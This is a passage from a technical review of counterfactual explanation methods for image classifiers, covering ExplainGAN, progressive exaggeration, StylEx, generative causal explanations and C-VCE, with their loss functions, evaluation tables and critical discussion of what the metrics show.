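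ExplainGAN mainly changed the right ventricle and the shape of the pericardium, the sac around the heart. Samangouei and colleagues concluded that the classifier relies on these two features and "interestingly not the right atrium".

The missing atrium is some evidence for their reading, since a network that had only learned to draw four-chamber views would have drawn all four chambers. But the count prior could also explain it. Once a new right ventricle has changed the label, adding an atrium makes the mask larger and can raise the loss, even if the classifier responds to atria too. The discriminator has the opposite effect, because real four-chamber views include a right atrium. Which effect is stronger depends on the loss weights the researchers chose. At most, the images show that changing the ventricle and pericardium was enough to change the label.

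Nobody knew what this classifier used, so the researchers had no correct answer to compare their reading with. They could have tested it by adding only a right atrium to two-chamber images and recording the classifier's score. Another test is to look at the classifier's errors on real images. According to Veitla and Bhasin, an operator who rotates the probe too little may leave the right ventricle visible in a two-chamber view. A classifier that relies on the right ventricle should often label such images "four-chamber". Samangouei and colleagues print a two-chamber image that is easily confused with a four-chamber view, but they don't report how the classifier labelled it.

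### Comparing the mask with heat maps

The researchers also tested whether the masks find regions that matter to the classifier, by treating them as saliency maps. For each map, they kept the areas above a threshold, divided them into connected segments and ranked the segments by their average value. They then replaced the segments with random noise, one after another, and measured how far the classifier's output fell. The score is the average fall over $K = 10$ steps:

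$$\frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big\langle f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and the angle brackets denote an average over all images. The comparison included Grad-CAM, occlusion (which covers one patch at a time and records the effect) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, which traces the output back through the network's layers to the pixels).

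| Method | MNIST, threshold 0.5 | MNIST, 0.7 | MNIST, 0.9 | Ultrasound, 0.5 | Ultrasound, 0.7 | Ultrasound, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 17.2 | 8 | – | – | 70 | 432 |
| Occlusion | 2,099 | 1,946 | 1,486 | 1,215 | 539 | 142 |
| LRP | 1,736 | 1,478 | 244 | 700 | 511 | 71 |
| ExplainGAN | 2,622 | 2,083 | 1,474 | 1,167 | 542 | 374 |

ExplainGAN ranked first in three of the six columns and second in the other three, even against the two additional gradient methods in the paper. This is a good result for a method not trained as a saliency map, and it suggests that the masked regions affect the classifier.

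The numbers are difficult to interpret. An average fall in a probability cannot exceed 1, so the paper must use another scale, which it does not explain. The score also does not correct for area, so a method with larger segments can score higher by destroying more of the image. Images with patches of random noise also lie off the data manifold, where the classifier may behave unusually.

### Substitutability

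To test the picture inside the mask, Samangouei and colleagues introduced substitutability, which measures how well generated images can replace real ones as training data. They retrain the classifier on generated images, labeled with their intended classes, and test it on real images. If the original classifier was 90% accurate and the retrained one is 45% accurate, the generated images are 50% substitutable.

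The following accuracies, in percent, come from replacing the real images of one class at a time. Each range covers the results for the two classes.

| Task | Transformed images | Composites | Real images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, two or four chambers | 94.2–95.5 | 91.4–95.6 | 99.6 |
| CelebA, glasses | 93.6–96.2 | 96.1–96.2 | 96.5 |
| CelebA, moustache | 75.2–76.7 | 71.4–74.1 | 83.9 |
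| CelebA, black hair | 74.8–75.7 | 77.4–79.1 | 84.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, coat or pullover | 73.7–75.8 | 69.1–84.8 | 94.1 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 98.6–99.0 | 98.5–98.6 | 99.0 |

The images of glasses and digits were nearly as useful as real ones. The moustache images were much less useful, although the examples in the paper look convincing. Dividing by the original accuracy makes weak results look better. If both classes are equally common, random guessing gives 50% accuracy, which would be a substitutability of 60% for moustaches.

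For ultrasound, the researchers also replaced all the training images at once. Accuracy was 99.7% with real images, 97.3% with ExplainGAN's transformed images, and 84.1% with images from CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate images from one collection to another and back. Removing ExplainGAN's mask lowered accuracy to 95.1%, and removing its reconstruction loss lowered it to 96.1%. These differences are small, and the paper reports no margins of error.

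The 97.3% accuracy is for the transformed images. Accuracy was only 91.4% with composites, which keep the original pixels outside the mask, so some of the information that made the transformed images good training data may lie there. The composites are the more precise explanations, and the printed classifier loss applies to them.

### What a high score can miss

Substitutability tests whether the images carry information about their labels, but not whether the original classifier uses the features the images show. The retrained classifier is a new network and may learn from different features.

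A generator can score well without any classifier to explain. *How good is my GAN?* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2018) uses the same procedure, called GAN-train, to measure the quality and diversity of a GAN's images, and notes that a perfect GAN would produce training data as good as the real images. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) also uses it to compare generative models. A perfect generator of four-chamber views would therefore get the top score even if the classifier being explained relied entirely on a caption in the corner of each scan.

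The label information does not even have to be visible. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) turned each photograph in a dataset into an adversarial example for a randomly chosen new class. They then trained a new classifier on these images with the new labels, which looked wrong to people. Its accuracy on real photographs was 63.3% for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 87.9% for a simplified version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after training on real images. By the definition above, the adversarial ImageNet pictures are 91% substitutable, about the same as the best of ExplainGAN's moustache images. The tasks differ, so these scores do not rank the methods, but they show that images can be highly substitutable while explaining nothing to a viewer.

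A method can also score highly while giving an incomplete explanation. In *DISSECT*, Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to give a positive label to pictures of simple objects if the object was red or the floor was cyan. Progressive exaggeration revealed only one of the two reasons, yet a classifier retrained with its images reached 99.2% accuracy. They also trained a smile classifier on faces in which everyone who smiled had blond hair or a fringe. Progressive exaggeration did not reveal the two biases but scored 93.0%, slightly more than their own method, DISSECT, which revealed both and scored 91.9%.

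A more direct measure is validity, the share of counterfactual images that the classifier assigns to the intended class. ExplainGAN does not report it. The paper proposes mask size as a measure of how local the changes are, but gives no values. The evidence that its images reflect what the classifier's decisions depend on therefore comes mainly from how the network was trained and from looking at examples.

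### Two classes and one classifier

ExplainGAN's design allows for only two classes, so the ten MNIST digits had to be tested in pairs. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) trains a separate CycleGAN for every pair of classes, so ten classes require 45 networks and a thousand would require 499,500. *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* avoids this by using a single generator that takes the desired class as an input.

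Each new classifier also needs a new explainer, because the old classifier's predictions determined both the groups of images and the classifier loss. If a hospital updates its ultrasound classifier, it must train ExplainGAN again or risk explaining the previous version. Training also needs the classifier's gradients, so it is impossible when human annotators provide the labels. *LeapFactual* simulates this case by replacing the annotators with CLIP, a network that matches images with text.

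*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) keeps the mask but uses no generator. For each classifier, it first identifies the pixels in real images that explain the classifier's label. It then uses their values to alter a masked region of the query image and enlarges the mask if the label does not change. If no combination of mask and values changes the label, the method returns no counterfactual.

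## Moving the classifier's score in set steps: progressive exaggeration

ExplainGAN produces one counterfactual per query image, so a viewer sees the image before and after the label changes but nothing in between. Progressive exaggeration (Singla and colleagues, 2019) also trains a network to redraw an image in a single pass, but it lets the user choose how far to move the classifier's score. Requesting larger and larger changes produces a series of images that runs from one class to the other.

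### One request

The explainer takes a query image $x$ and a requested change $\delta$, and returns an image $x_\delta$ with

$$f(x_\delta) \approx f(x) + \delta$$

To make the request easy for a network to handle, Singla and colleagues divide the range of scores into equal bins. Steps of 0.1 give ten bins, numbered here from 0 to 9. Suppose the classifier gives a face a score of 0.23 for "smiling" and the user asks for a change of +0.5. The target is 0.73, so the face has to move from bin 2 to bin 7. An encoder $E$ compresses the face to a latent code, and the generator $G$ draws a new face from that code and the bin number:

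$$x_\delta = G(E(x), 7)$$

The same code with bin 9 should give a face that the classifier scores even higher for smiling, and with bin 2 it should give back the original face. A requested change of +0.9 is impossible for this face because no score can exceed 1.

The generator receives only the number 7, so it has no direct information about where between 0.7 and 0.8 the score should fall. Narrower bins would specify the score more precisely but make training harder. Each training batch needs enough images from every bin, so more bins require larger batches, and GPU memory limits the batch size. With too few bins, the images change abruptly from one step to the next.

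### Three conditions and their losses

Singla and colleagues want the explainer to meet three conditions, and they train the encoder and generator with a loss for each.

The first is data consistency, which means that the generated images should look like real ones. A conditional GAN enforces this. Its discriminator $D$ receives an image together with a bin number and judges whether the image could be a real one from that bin. For a real photograph, the bin comes from the classifier's own score. The discriminator minimises

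$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, 1 - D(x, c_0))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, 1 + D(x_\delta, c_\delta))\big]$$

where $c_0$ is the query image's bin and $c_\delta$ the requested bin. It thereby learns to give real images values above 1 and generated ones values below −1. The encoder and generator work against it by raising $D(x_\delta, c_\delta)$.

The discriminator's output is the sum of a term for realism and a term for how well the image fits its bin. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the discriminator extracts from the image, the second term for bin $k$ is

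$$r(k \mid x) = \sum_{i<k} v_i^{T} \phi(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a list of learned weights that in effect test whether the image belongs above bin $i$. Bin 7 uses the weights $v_0$ to $v_6$, and bin 6 uses the same ones except $v_6$. Neighbouring bins therefore share most of their weights, which builds the order of the bins into the network. If every bin had separate weights, the network would treat bins 6 and 7 as no more alike than bins 0 and 7.

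The second condition is compatibility with the classifier, meaning that the generated image should actually receive the requested score. The discriminator cannot guarantee this, since it only imitates the classifier's sorting. Singla and colleagues therefore run the classifier on the generated image and penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With requested score $p$ and obtained score $q$, it is

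$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.73. If the generator returned the face unchanged, with a score of 0.23, the penalty would be 0.56. The penalty would be only 0.04 for a face with a score of 0.60, and zero for one with a score of exactly 0.73. Reducing this penalty during training requires gradient access to the classifier.

The third condition is self consistency, and it has two parts. A request for no change should return the query image, and reversing a change should restore it. The corresponding losses are

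$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x - G(E(x), c_0) \rVert_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \lVert x - G(E(x_\delta), c_0) \rVert_1$$

For the face in the example, the second loss is computed by encoding the generated smiling face again and generating an image for bin 2. This image should match the original photograph pixel by pixel, which is possible only if the smiling face keeps the background and the details that identify the person, such as the shape of the nose.

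### What each loss contributes

Singla and colleagues tested how much each loss matters by retraining the explainer with different loss weights. The classifier being explained separates young from old faces. In the standard version, the GAN loss and the classifier loss have weight 1 and the two consistency losses have weight 100. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the face verification rate, which is the share of generated faces that a separate face recognition network matches to the person in the query image.

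| Version | FID (lower is better) | Face verification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 53.4 | 72.2% |
| No GAN loss | 67.2 | 99.8% |
| No classifier loss | 44.9 | 99.4% |
| Classifier loss 100 times stronger | 71.2 | 42.2% |
| No consistency losses | 72.2 | 0.0% |

Without the consistency losses, the generated images don't preserve the person's identity at all. Removing the classifier loss improves both face verification and FID, which shows that neither measures how good an explanation is. An explainer that returned every photograph unchanged would do very well on both without explaining anything. Changing the classifier's score makes the images less realistic and less like the original person, and the loss weights determine how much. The standard weights are not clearly the best compromise, since lowering the weight of the consistency losses from 100 to 10 raised face verification to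 88.8% but worsened the FID to 65.7.

### Image quality against xGEMs

Singla and colleagues compared their images with those from xGEMs, using faces from CelebA and chest X-rays from CheXpert, a collection of 224,000 X-rays from 65,000 patients. The X-ray classifier predicted whether an X-ray showed cardiomegaly, an abnormally enlarged heart.

| Measure | Classifier | xGEMs | Progressive exaggeration |
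|---|---|---|---|
| Overall FID | Smiling | 106.3 | 35.8 |
| Overall FID | Young | 117.9 | 53.4 |
| Overall FID | Cardiomegaly | 326.3 | 58.1 |
| Face verification | Smiling | 0% | 85.3% |
| Face verification | Young | 0% | 72.2% |

The 0% for xGEMs is mainly due to blur rather than a failure of its search. The researchers took a publicly available autoencoder with its default settings and extended it from 64 by 64 pixels to 128 by 128. The recognition network could not match its blurred faces to anyone. The comparison therefore reflects the two generators more than the two ways of finding a counterfactual image, just as DiVE's better images came largely from its autoencoder. Age is harder than smiling for progressive exaggeration too, probably because ageing changes the whole face and a smile changes only part of it.

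The classifier's scores for the generated images matched the requested scores almost perfectly for age, and less closely for smiling and cardiomegaly.

The method worked less well on X-rays than on faces. The generator preserved the size and shape of the lungs but often lost finer anatomy, such as the shape of the collar bones and breasts. Singla and colleagues also checked how often a generated image was closer to its own query image than to any other generated image, measured in the encoder's latent space. This was true of 88.0% of the images for smiling but only 27.9% for cardiomegaly. The figure for cardiomegaly may be low partly because some patients appear in the collection several times, and the test treats each of their X-rays as a different person. Even so, a physician who compares a query X-ray with its counterfactual image will see differences in the collar bones that have nothing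 to do with the heart, and must know to disregard them.

### Do the generated hearts grow?

Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, has a definition that one can measure on an X-ray, while there is no such reference for what a smile classifier ought to use. If a cardiomegaly classifier uses heart size, the heart in the generated images should grow as the requested score rises.

To test this, Singla and colleagues trained a segmentation network to outline the heart in real X-rays. They then found the deformation that aligned each query image with its generated version and applied it to the heart's outline to get the heart size in the generated image. The average heart size rose with the requested score. The explainer was trained without heart measurements, so this agreement with the definition of the disease is encouraging.

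They also compared heart sizes in four groups. Two consisted of real X-rays, healthy ones with a score below 0.1 and diseased ones with a score above 0.9. The other two contained the counterfactual images made from them, in which the healthy X-rays had become diseased and the diseased ones healthy. The printed results of the t-tests, which compare group averages, are as follows:

| Groups compared | Type of test | p-value |
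|---|---|---|
| Real healthy images and their diseased counterfactuals | Paired | far below 0.001 |
| Real diseased images and their healthy counterfactuals | Paired | far below 0.001 |
| Real healthy and generated healthy images | Independent | above 0.01 |
| Real diseased and generated diseased images | Independent | below 0.01 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true averages were equal. The paired tests leave little doubt that changing the score changed the heart. From the independent tests, Singla and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently reject the hypothesis that real and generated hearts have the same average size. But the printed p-value for the diseased group is below 0.01, which is normally a reason to reject that hypothesis and suggests that generated diseased hearts differ in size from real ones. The result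 for the healthy group is also weak support for their conclusion, because a p-value "above 0.01" could be 0.02, and failing to find a difference does not show that the averages are equal.

The increase in heart size also doesn't prove that the classifier relies on heart size. The discriminator compares each generated X-ray with real ones from the requested bin. If patients in the top bin tend to have large hearts, the discriminator will push the generator to draw large hearts, even if the classifier responds to another feature that often occurs with them.

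### What "Explaining the Black-box Smoothly" changed

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, adapted the method to chest X-rays. The user requests a target score, such as 0.9, instead of a change in score, although the generator still works with ten bins. The images are larger, at 256 by 256 pixels, and come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,000 X-rays. They trained three explainers for one classifier, covering cardiomegaly, edema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid between the lungs and the chest wall).

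The main addition is a new reconstruction loss that protects small details. It replaces the plain pixel difference in both consistency losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{\lVert S_j(x) \odot (x - x') \rVert_1}{\sum S_j(x)} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(O(x) \,\|\, O(x')\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the reconstruction. $S_j(x)$ marks the pixels of region $j$, such as the heart or lungs, and the denominator is the number of those pixels. Suppose the heart covers 5,000 pixels and the background 40,000. A total brightness error of 500 adds 0.1 to the loss if it lies in the heart, but only 0.0125 if it lies in the background. An ordinary average over the whole image would give both errors the same weight. In the second term, $O$ is a detector that estimates the probability that a region contains a foreign object such as a pacemaker. The term grows if the detector finds the object in the original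 but not in the reconstruction.

The new loss preserved more objects, but many still disappeared. The detector found 52% of the pacemakers again in the counterfactual images, up from 40% with the old loss, and 63% of other hardware, up from 32%. The detector may have missed some objects that were still there, since its accuracy is about 80%.

A vanished pacemaker could easily mislead a physician into thinking that the classifier associates pacemakers with heart disease. In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, an earlier preprint of this work, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does. They erased the pacemakers from 300 X-rays that the classifier had labelled positive for cardiomegaly and filled each gap from its surroundings. The classifier's output changed by only 0.03 on average. The pacemakers therefore probably vanish because of generator errors, not because the classifier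 relies on them.

The 2023 paper compares the revised method with xGEMs and with CycleGAN, which translates X-rays between the positive and negative groups without using the classifier during training. A counterfactual image counted as valid only if its score differed from the query image's by more than 0.8, which is stricter than requiring a change of label.

| Validity | Revised method | xGEMs | CycleGAN |
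|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Edema | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

CycleGAN produced the most realistic images and kept 91% of the pacemakers. For cardiomegaly, the revised method's FID was 2.4 to 4.3 times CycleGAN's, and that of xGEMs was 5.6 to 12.5 times CycleGAN's. But about half of CycleGAN's images did not move the score far enough, so they explain little about this classifier. The revised method improves on xGEMs mainly in realism, because xGEMs changed the score just as reliably for two of the three diseases.

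### Two clinical measures

Singla and colleagues also introduced measurements that physicians use. For cardiomegaly, they chose the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 indicates the disease. For pleural effusion, they looked at the costophrenic recess, the corner where the diaphragm meets the chest wall, which is normally sharp but is blunted by fluid. Marking the angle requires an expert, so they trained a detector that scores how healthy each corner looks.

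The preprint gives the averages for real and generated images. "Negative" means a classifier score below 0.2 and "positive" a score above 0.8.

| Measure | Real negative | Generated negative | Real positive | Generated positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiothoracic ratio | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Healthy-recess score | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Both measures change as medically expected. When the explainer turns a negative X-ray positive, the heart widens and the corner looks less healthy, and the reverse happens when it turns a positive X-ray negative. All four paired tests gave p-values below 0.0001.

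The sizes of the changes are more informative than the p-values. Real positive hearts are wider than real negative ones by 0.10, but the explainer widened negative hearts by only 0.03 on average before their score passed 0.8. It narrowed positive hearts by 0.14, which made them narrower than real negative hearts. For pleural effusion, it closed only part of the gap in either direction. In the independent tests, generated images differed significantly from real images of the same class on both measures, which contradicts the earlier suggestion that generated and real images have similar heart sizes.

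Generated positive X-rays thus receive high scores even though their hearts are, on average, at the clinical threshold. The classifier may also respond to something besides the ratio that the generator adds at the same time, or the segmentation network may measure generated hearts wrongly. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic ratio is inaccurate and that the recess detector performs suboptimally. The printed figures for pleural effusion also contain an error, because one average difference, −0.19, lies outside its confidence interval of −0.18 to −0.09.

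They also subtracted one extreme image of each series from the other and used the resulting difference map like a heat map. When they erased the most important pixels first, the classifier's output for cardiomegaly and pleural effusion fell faster with this map than with three saliency methods, but its output for edema fell more slowly than with any of them. They also could not find one simple clinical measure for edema, because it has many possible signs, which differ between patients.

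### What a graded series adds to a single flip

A single counterfactual image shows that some combination of changes was enough to alter the label. A series also shows how the visible changes relate to the score. If the heart grows a little at each step, this is consistent with a classifier that responds gradually to heart size. If the heart stays the same size until the score reaches 0.6 while the lungs become cloudier, heart size can't have moved the score over that range.

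The series also makes faint differences easier to notice, because the viewer can compare the two extremes rather than the query image and one just across the boundary. In an experiment, crowd workers could order pairs from opposite ends more easily. The series is also useful for images far from the boundary. A face with a score of 0.95 needs a large change before its label switches, but reducing the score to 0.7 may already show which features support the label.

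One can also use a series to check the explainer, by plotting the requested scores against the obtained ones. If they do not rise together, the pictures do not match their labels. In some recent work, a counterfactual has to shift the score but need not change the predicted class. *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (2025) alters CT scans by moving their latent codes, a few slices at a time. For 77 positive scans, the average output fell from 0.24 to 0.15, which was still three times the average of 0.05 for 322 negative scans.

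Progressive exaggeration finds only one route across the decision boundary, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues note, though a smooth series can make the explanation look complete. All the features on that route change together. When the series for a smile classifier trained on confounded data changes a person's apparent sex along with the smile, the viewer can't remove one change to see the effect of the other.

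### Exaggerating past the boundary

Equal steps in the score correspond to unequal steps in the evidence behind it. A two-class classifier usually computes an unbounded number $a$ and converts it to a score with $f = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.6 requires an increase in $a$ of about 0.4, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 requires 2.4. The top bin therefore contains very different images, from those that barely reach it to those with extreme values of $a$. If the requested score is exactly 1, the KL penalty becomes $-\log f(x_\delta)$, which keeps shrinking as $a$ grows, so only the discriminator and the consistency losses limit the exaggeration.

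Poor calibration adds to the problem. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images that it scores at 0.7 belong to the class. In *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022) warn that explainers are more likely to make irrelevant changes when the classifier is poorly calibrated. To address this, they train the classifier with a method that calibrates its uncertainty. For an existing classifier that was not trained this way, a step from 0.8 to 0.9 may correspond to no real difference in the likelihood of disease, but the explainer must still change the image to produce that step.

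The discriminator offers limited protection at the extremes. Its training included real X-rays from the top bin, but none showing this patient's ribcage with a top-bin heart, and such a combination may not exist. Measurements show overshooting in the generated negative X-rays, where the hearts are too narrow. Their average ratio of 0.42 is anatomically possible but not typical of real X-rays that the classifier scores equally low.

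There are weaker signs of the same problem in the face images. For smiling, the FID was 35.8 overall but 46.9 in the top tenth of the score range and 56.3 in the bottom tenth. FID tends to be higher for smaller groups of images, so part of this gap may come from sample size. Comparing the images at each end with a sample of the same size from the middle of the range would show how much of the gap comes from the exaggeration.

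## Separating the change into single attributes

As progressive exaggeration moves an image across the decision boundary, the features it alters all change together. If a face comes out with lighter hair, smoother skin and a different background, the viewer cannot tell which of the three changes affected the classifier's score. Finding out means changing one attribute while leaving the others alone, then running the classifier again. This requires a generator with a separate control for each attribute.

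### A generator trained for one classifier

*Explaining in Style* introduced StylEx in 2021. StylEx gets its controls for individual attributes from StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates detailed images. StyleGAN2 converts its latent code into many numbers, called style coordinates, that adjust the network's layers. In 2020, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman found that single coordinates often control single visible attributes.

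An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns only from images, so it may have no coordinate for a detail that matters to the classifier. Retinal scans are a good example, because the signs of disease can be small and a scan without them still looks realistic. The StylEx researchers therefore involve the classifier in training:

1. Run the classifier on a training image $x$ to get its output $f(x)$.
2. Compress the image to a latent code $E(x)$ with an encoder.
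3. Append $f(x)$ to the code and convert the combined list into style coordinates.
4. Generate an image $x'$ from these coordinates and compare it with $x$.

The encoder and generator learn by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x') \,\|\, f(x)\big)$$

The first term is the GAN loss, and the second is a smoothness term that StyleGAN2 normally uses. The reconstruction loss compares the two images by pixels, LPIPS and latent codes. The last term penalises reconstructions that the classifier scores differently from the original. If the generator leaves out a tiny lesion, the pixel difference barely changes, but the classifier's output may change a lot.

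StylEx trains its generator with the score the image already has, whereas progressive exaggeration trains its generator on requested scores. After training, StylEx changes the style coordinates one at a time.

### Testing one coordinate at a time

A search procedure called AttFind finds the coordinates that affect the classifier. To explain the class "dog", it starts with images that the classifier assigns to another class, such as "cat":

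1. Raise and lower each style coordinate separately in every image, and run the classifier on the results.
2. Record how much each change increases the logit for "dog", the unbounded number that the classifier converts into a score.
3. Average these increases over all images. Discard any coordinate that increases the logit on average both when raised and when lowered.
4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
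5. Remove the images in which this change increased the logit by more than a threshold $t$, and repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list is long enough.

The fifth step makes the result more than a ranking by average effect. In this invented example with four cats, the threshold is 1:

| Coordinate | Cat A | Cat B | Cat C | Cat D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
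| Pupils | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Mouth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

AttFind selects the ears first and removes cats A and B, which the ears already explain. For the two remaining cats, the average effect is 0.15 for the pupils and 1.3 for the mouth, so it selects the mouth next. The pupils had a larger average effect at the start, but mostly on the two cats that were removed.

The same measurements can explain the classifier's output for a single image. The simplest way is to show the few coordinates that affect that output most. If no single change is enough to switch the label, a greedy search adds coordinates one at a time until it switches. For one diseased leaf, three changes with small individual effects together made the classifier label it healthy.

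AttFind needs only the classifier's outputs, but training the generator requires gradient access. A new classifier also needs a new generator.

### How many attributes it takes

The researchers tested StylEx on seven classifiers, each at least 95% accurate. The classifiers covered cats and dogs, species of wild cat, perceived gender, perceived age, healthy and sick leaves, 200 species of bird, and retinal scans with and without diabetic macular edema (a swelling at the centre of the retina). For six of the classifiers, the researchers used 1,000 random images to measure how often changing up to ten attributes switched the label.

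| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | Wu and colleagues' selection, ordinary StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cats | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

The methods in the last two columns use the same kind of generator but choose coordinates differently. The method of Wu and colleagues picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the classes, but a coordinate can differ between classes without affecting the classifier. AttFind changes each coordinate and observes the effect on the classifier's output, which works far better for faces.

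The first two columns show the effect of including the classifier in training. The effect is very small for faces, presumably because any good generator of faces must learn to draw glasses and wrinkles. It is large for retinal scans, because the generator trained without the classifier drew only healthy retinas.

Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes rarely switched the classifier's label. Changing 40 switched it for 94% of the images, but an explanation with 40 parts is hard to take in.

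### Can people recognise the attributes?

In the first part of a user study, participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then picked which of two other animations showed the same attribute. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With StylEx, participants were right 96.0% of the time for perceived gender, 98.3% for perceived age, 93.3% for cats and dogs, and 91.6% for leaves. With the coordinates that Wu and colleagues' method selected, the figures were 78.3%, 85.0%, 65.0% and 91.0%.

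In the second part, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, all the descriptions shared a word, such as "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. With the other method, this was true of fewer than half of the coordinates.

The results are good for faces and pets, which the researchers chose for the second part because most people know them well. Neither part included retinal scans, where StylEx switched the most labels. However, the researchers report that the top retinal attributes match known signs of the disease.

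### Attributes that act together

Changing one attribute at a time can miss a reason for a label when the picture contains another reason that is sufficient on its own. For example, a classifier in *DISSECT* gave a positive label if the object was red or the floor was cyan. In a picture with both, changing only the object's colour leaves the label positive, and so does changing only the floor's, so neither attribute seems to matter. A search over the whole dataset would still find both, through pictures that have only one of them.

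de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, handle such interactions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Starting from a picture with neither attribute, one adds them in every possible order and averages the increase that each one brings. The first to arrive raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets a value of ½.

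One test of Shapley values used a classifier with a known rule, which counted the white pixels in the top half of simple pictures of shapes. The Shapley values correctly assigned most of the credit to vertical position and size, and little to shape, orientation or horizontal position. This is stronger evidence than a plausible picture of a face, because the right answer was known. But Shapley values are numbers, so a viewer still needs generated images to see what each attribute is.

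### Learning factors by their effect on the classifier

StylEx trains a generator and then searches it for useful coordinates. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, instead decide before training which latent numbers should affect the classifier. They divide the code into causal factors $\alpha$, which should change the classifier's output $Y$, and other factors $\beta$, which only help to draw the image. The generator $g$ is trained to maximise

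$$I(\alpha; Y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{D}\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\, p(X)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how closely the generated images match the distribution $p(X)$ of real ones. The first term is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing $\alpha$ reveals about the output:

$$I(\alpha; Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\alpha, Y)}{p(\alpha)\,p(Y)}\right]$$

This is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if two classes are equally common and $\alpha$ completely determines the label, and zero if $\alpha$ has no effect.

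Mutual information normally measures correlation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that in their model it equals a measure of causal influence, defined by what happens to $Y$ when someone sets $\alpha$ to a chosen value. The proof relies on the latent factors being independent, so setting $\alpha$ gives no information about $\beta$. They caution that the causal interpretation is only as valid as these modelling assumptions.

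One explanation of a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s used one causal factor and seven others. The causal factor opened and closed the loops that distinguish the digits, while the others changed features such as slant and thickness without affecting the label. In a test with pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, setting a causal factor to a random value clearly lowered the classifier's accuracy, but doing the same with the other factors hardly affected it.

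The objective does not always separate two reasons. In a two-dimensional example, the classifier gives a positive label only if two conditions hold. With mutual information alone, both causal factors point in the same direction, which helps satisfy both conditions at once. The factors separate only when $\lambda$ is large enough, because a generator with two identical factors matches the data poorly. *Explaining in Style* describes this method as the closest in spirit to StylEx, but notes that it works only on small images.

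### Concepts named in advance

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each number stands for an attribute that people have named and labelled in the training data, so no one has to interpret the coordinates afterwards. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) places one inside the denoising network of a diffusion model. In this method, C-VCE, the user changes "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the network denoises a noisy version of the face with that value fixed.

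The classifier that predicts these concepts is part of the generative model and is trained on CelebA's attribute labels, not on the outputs of the classifier to be explained. An independent classifier measures whether the finished image has the new attribute and, according to the paper's overview, supplies the gradients for a mask that limits where the image can change. C-VCE therefore mainly shows what its own diffusion model has learned about smiling. It would make the same edit for two independent classifiers that base the label "smiling" on quite different features, except for the effect of the mask.

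Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, which steers a diffusion model with a classifier's gradients. For smiling, C-VCE changed the label for 97.9% of the faces and L-DVCE for 99.8%, but C-VCE's average pixel change was 31% smaller. When they asked for beards on women, a combination that is rare in CelebA, L-DVCE succeeded in 74.8% of cases and C-VCE in 1.3%.

C-VCE doesn't generate bearded women, which its paper presents as an advantage because such images looked unnatural. This is a drawback when explaining an independent classifier, because testing whether the classifier responds to a beard regardless of gender requires images of bearded women.

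### One direction for a whole dataset

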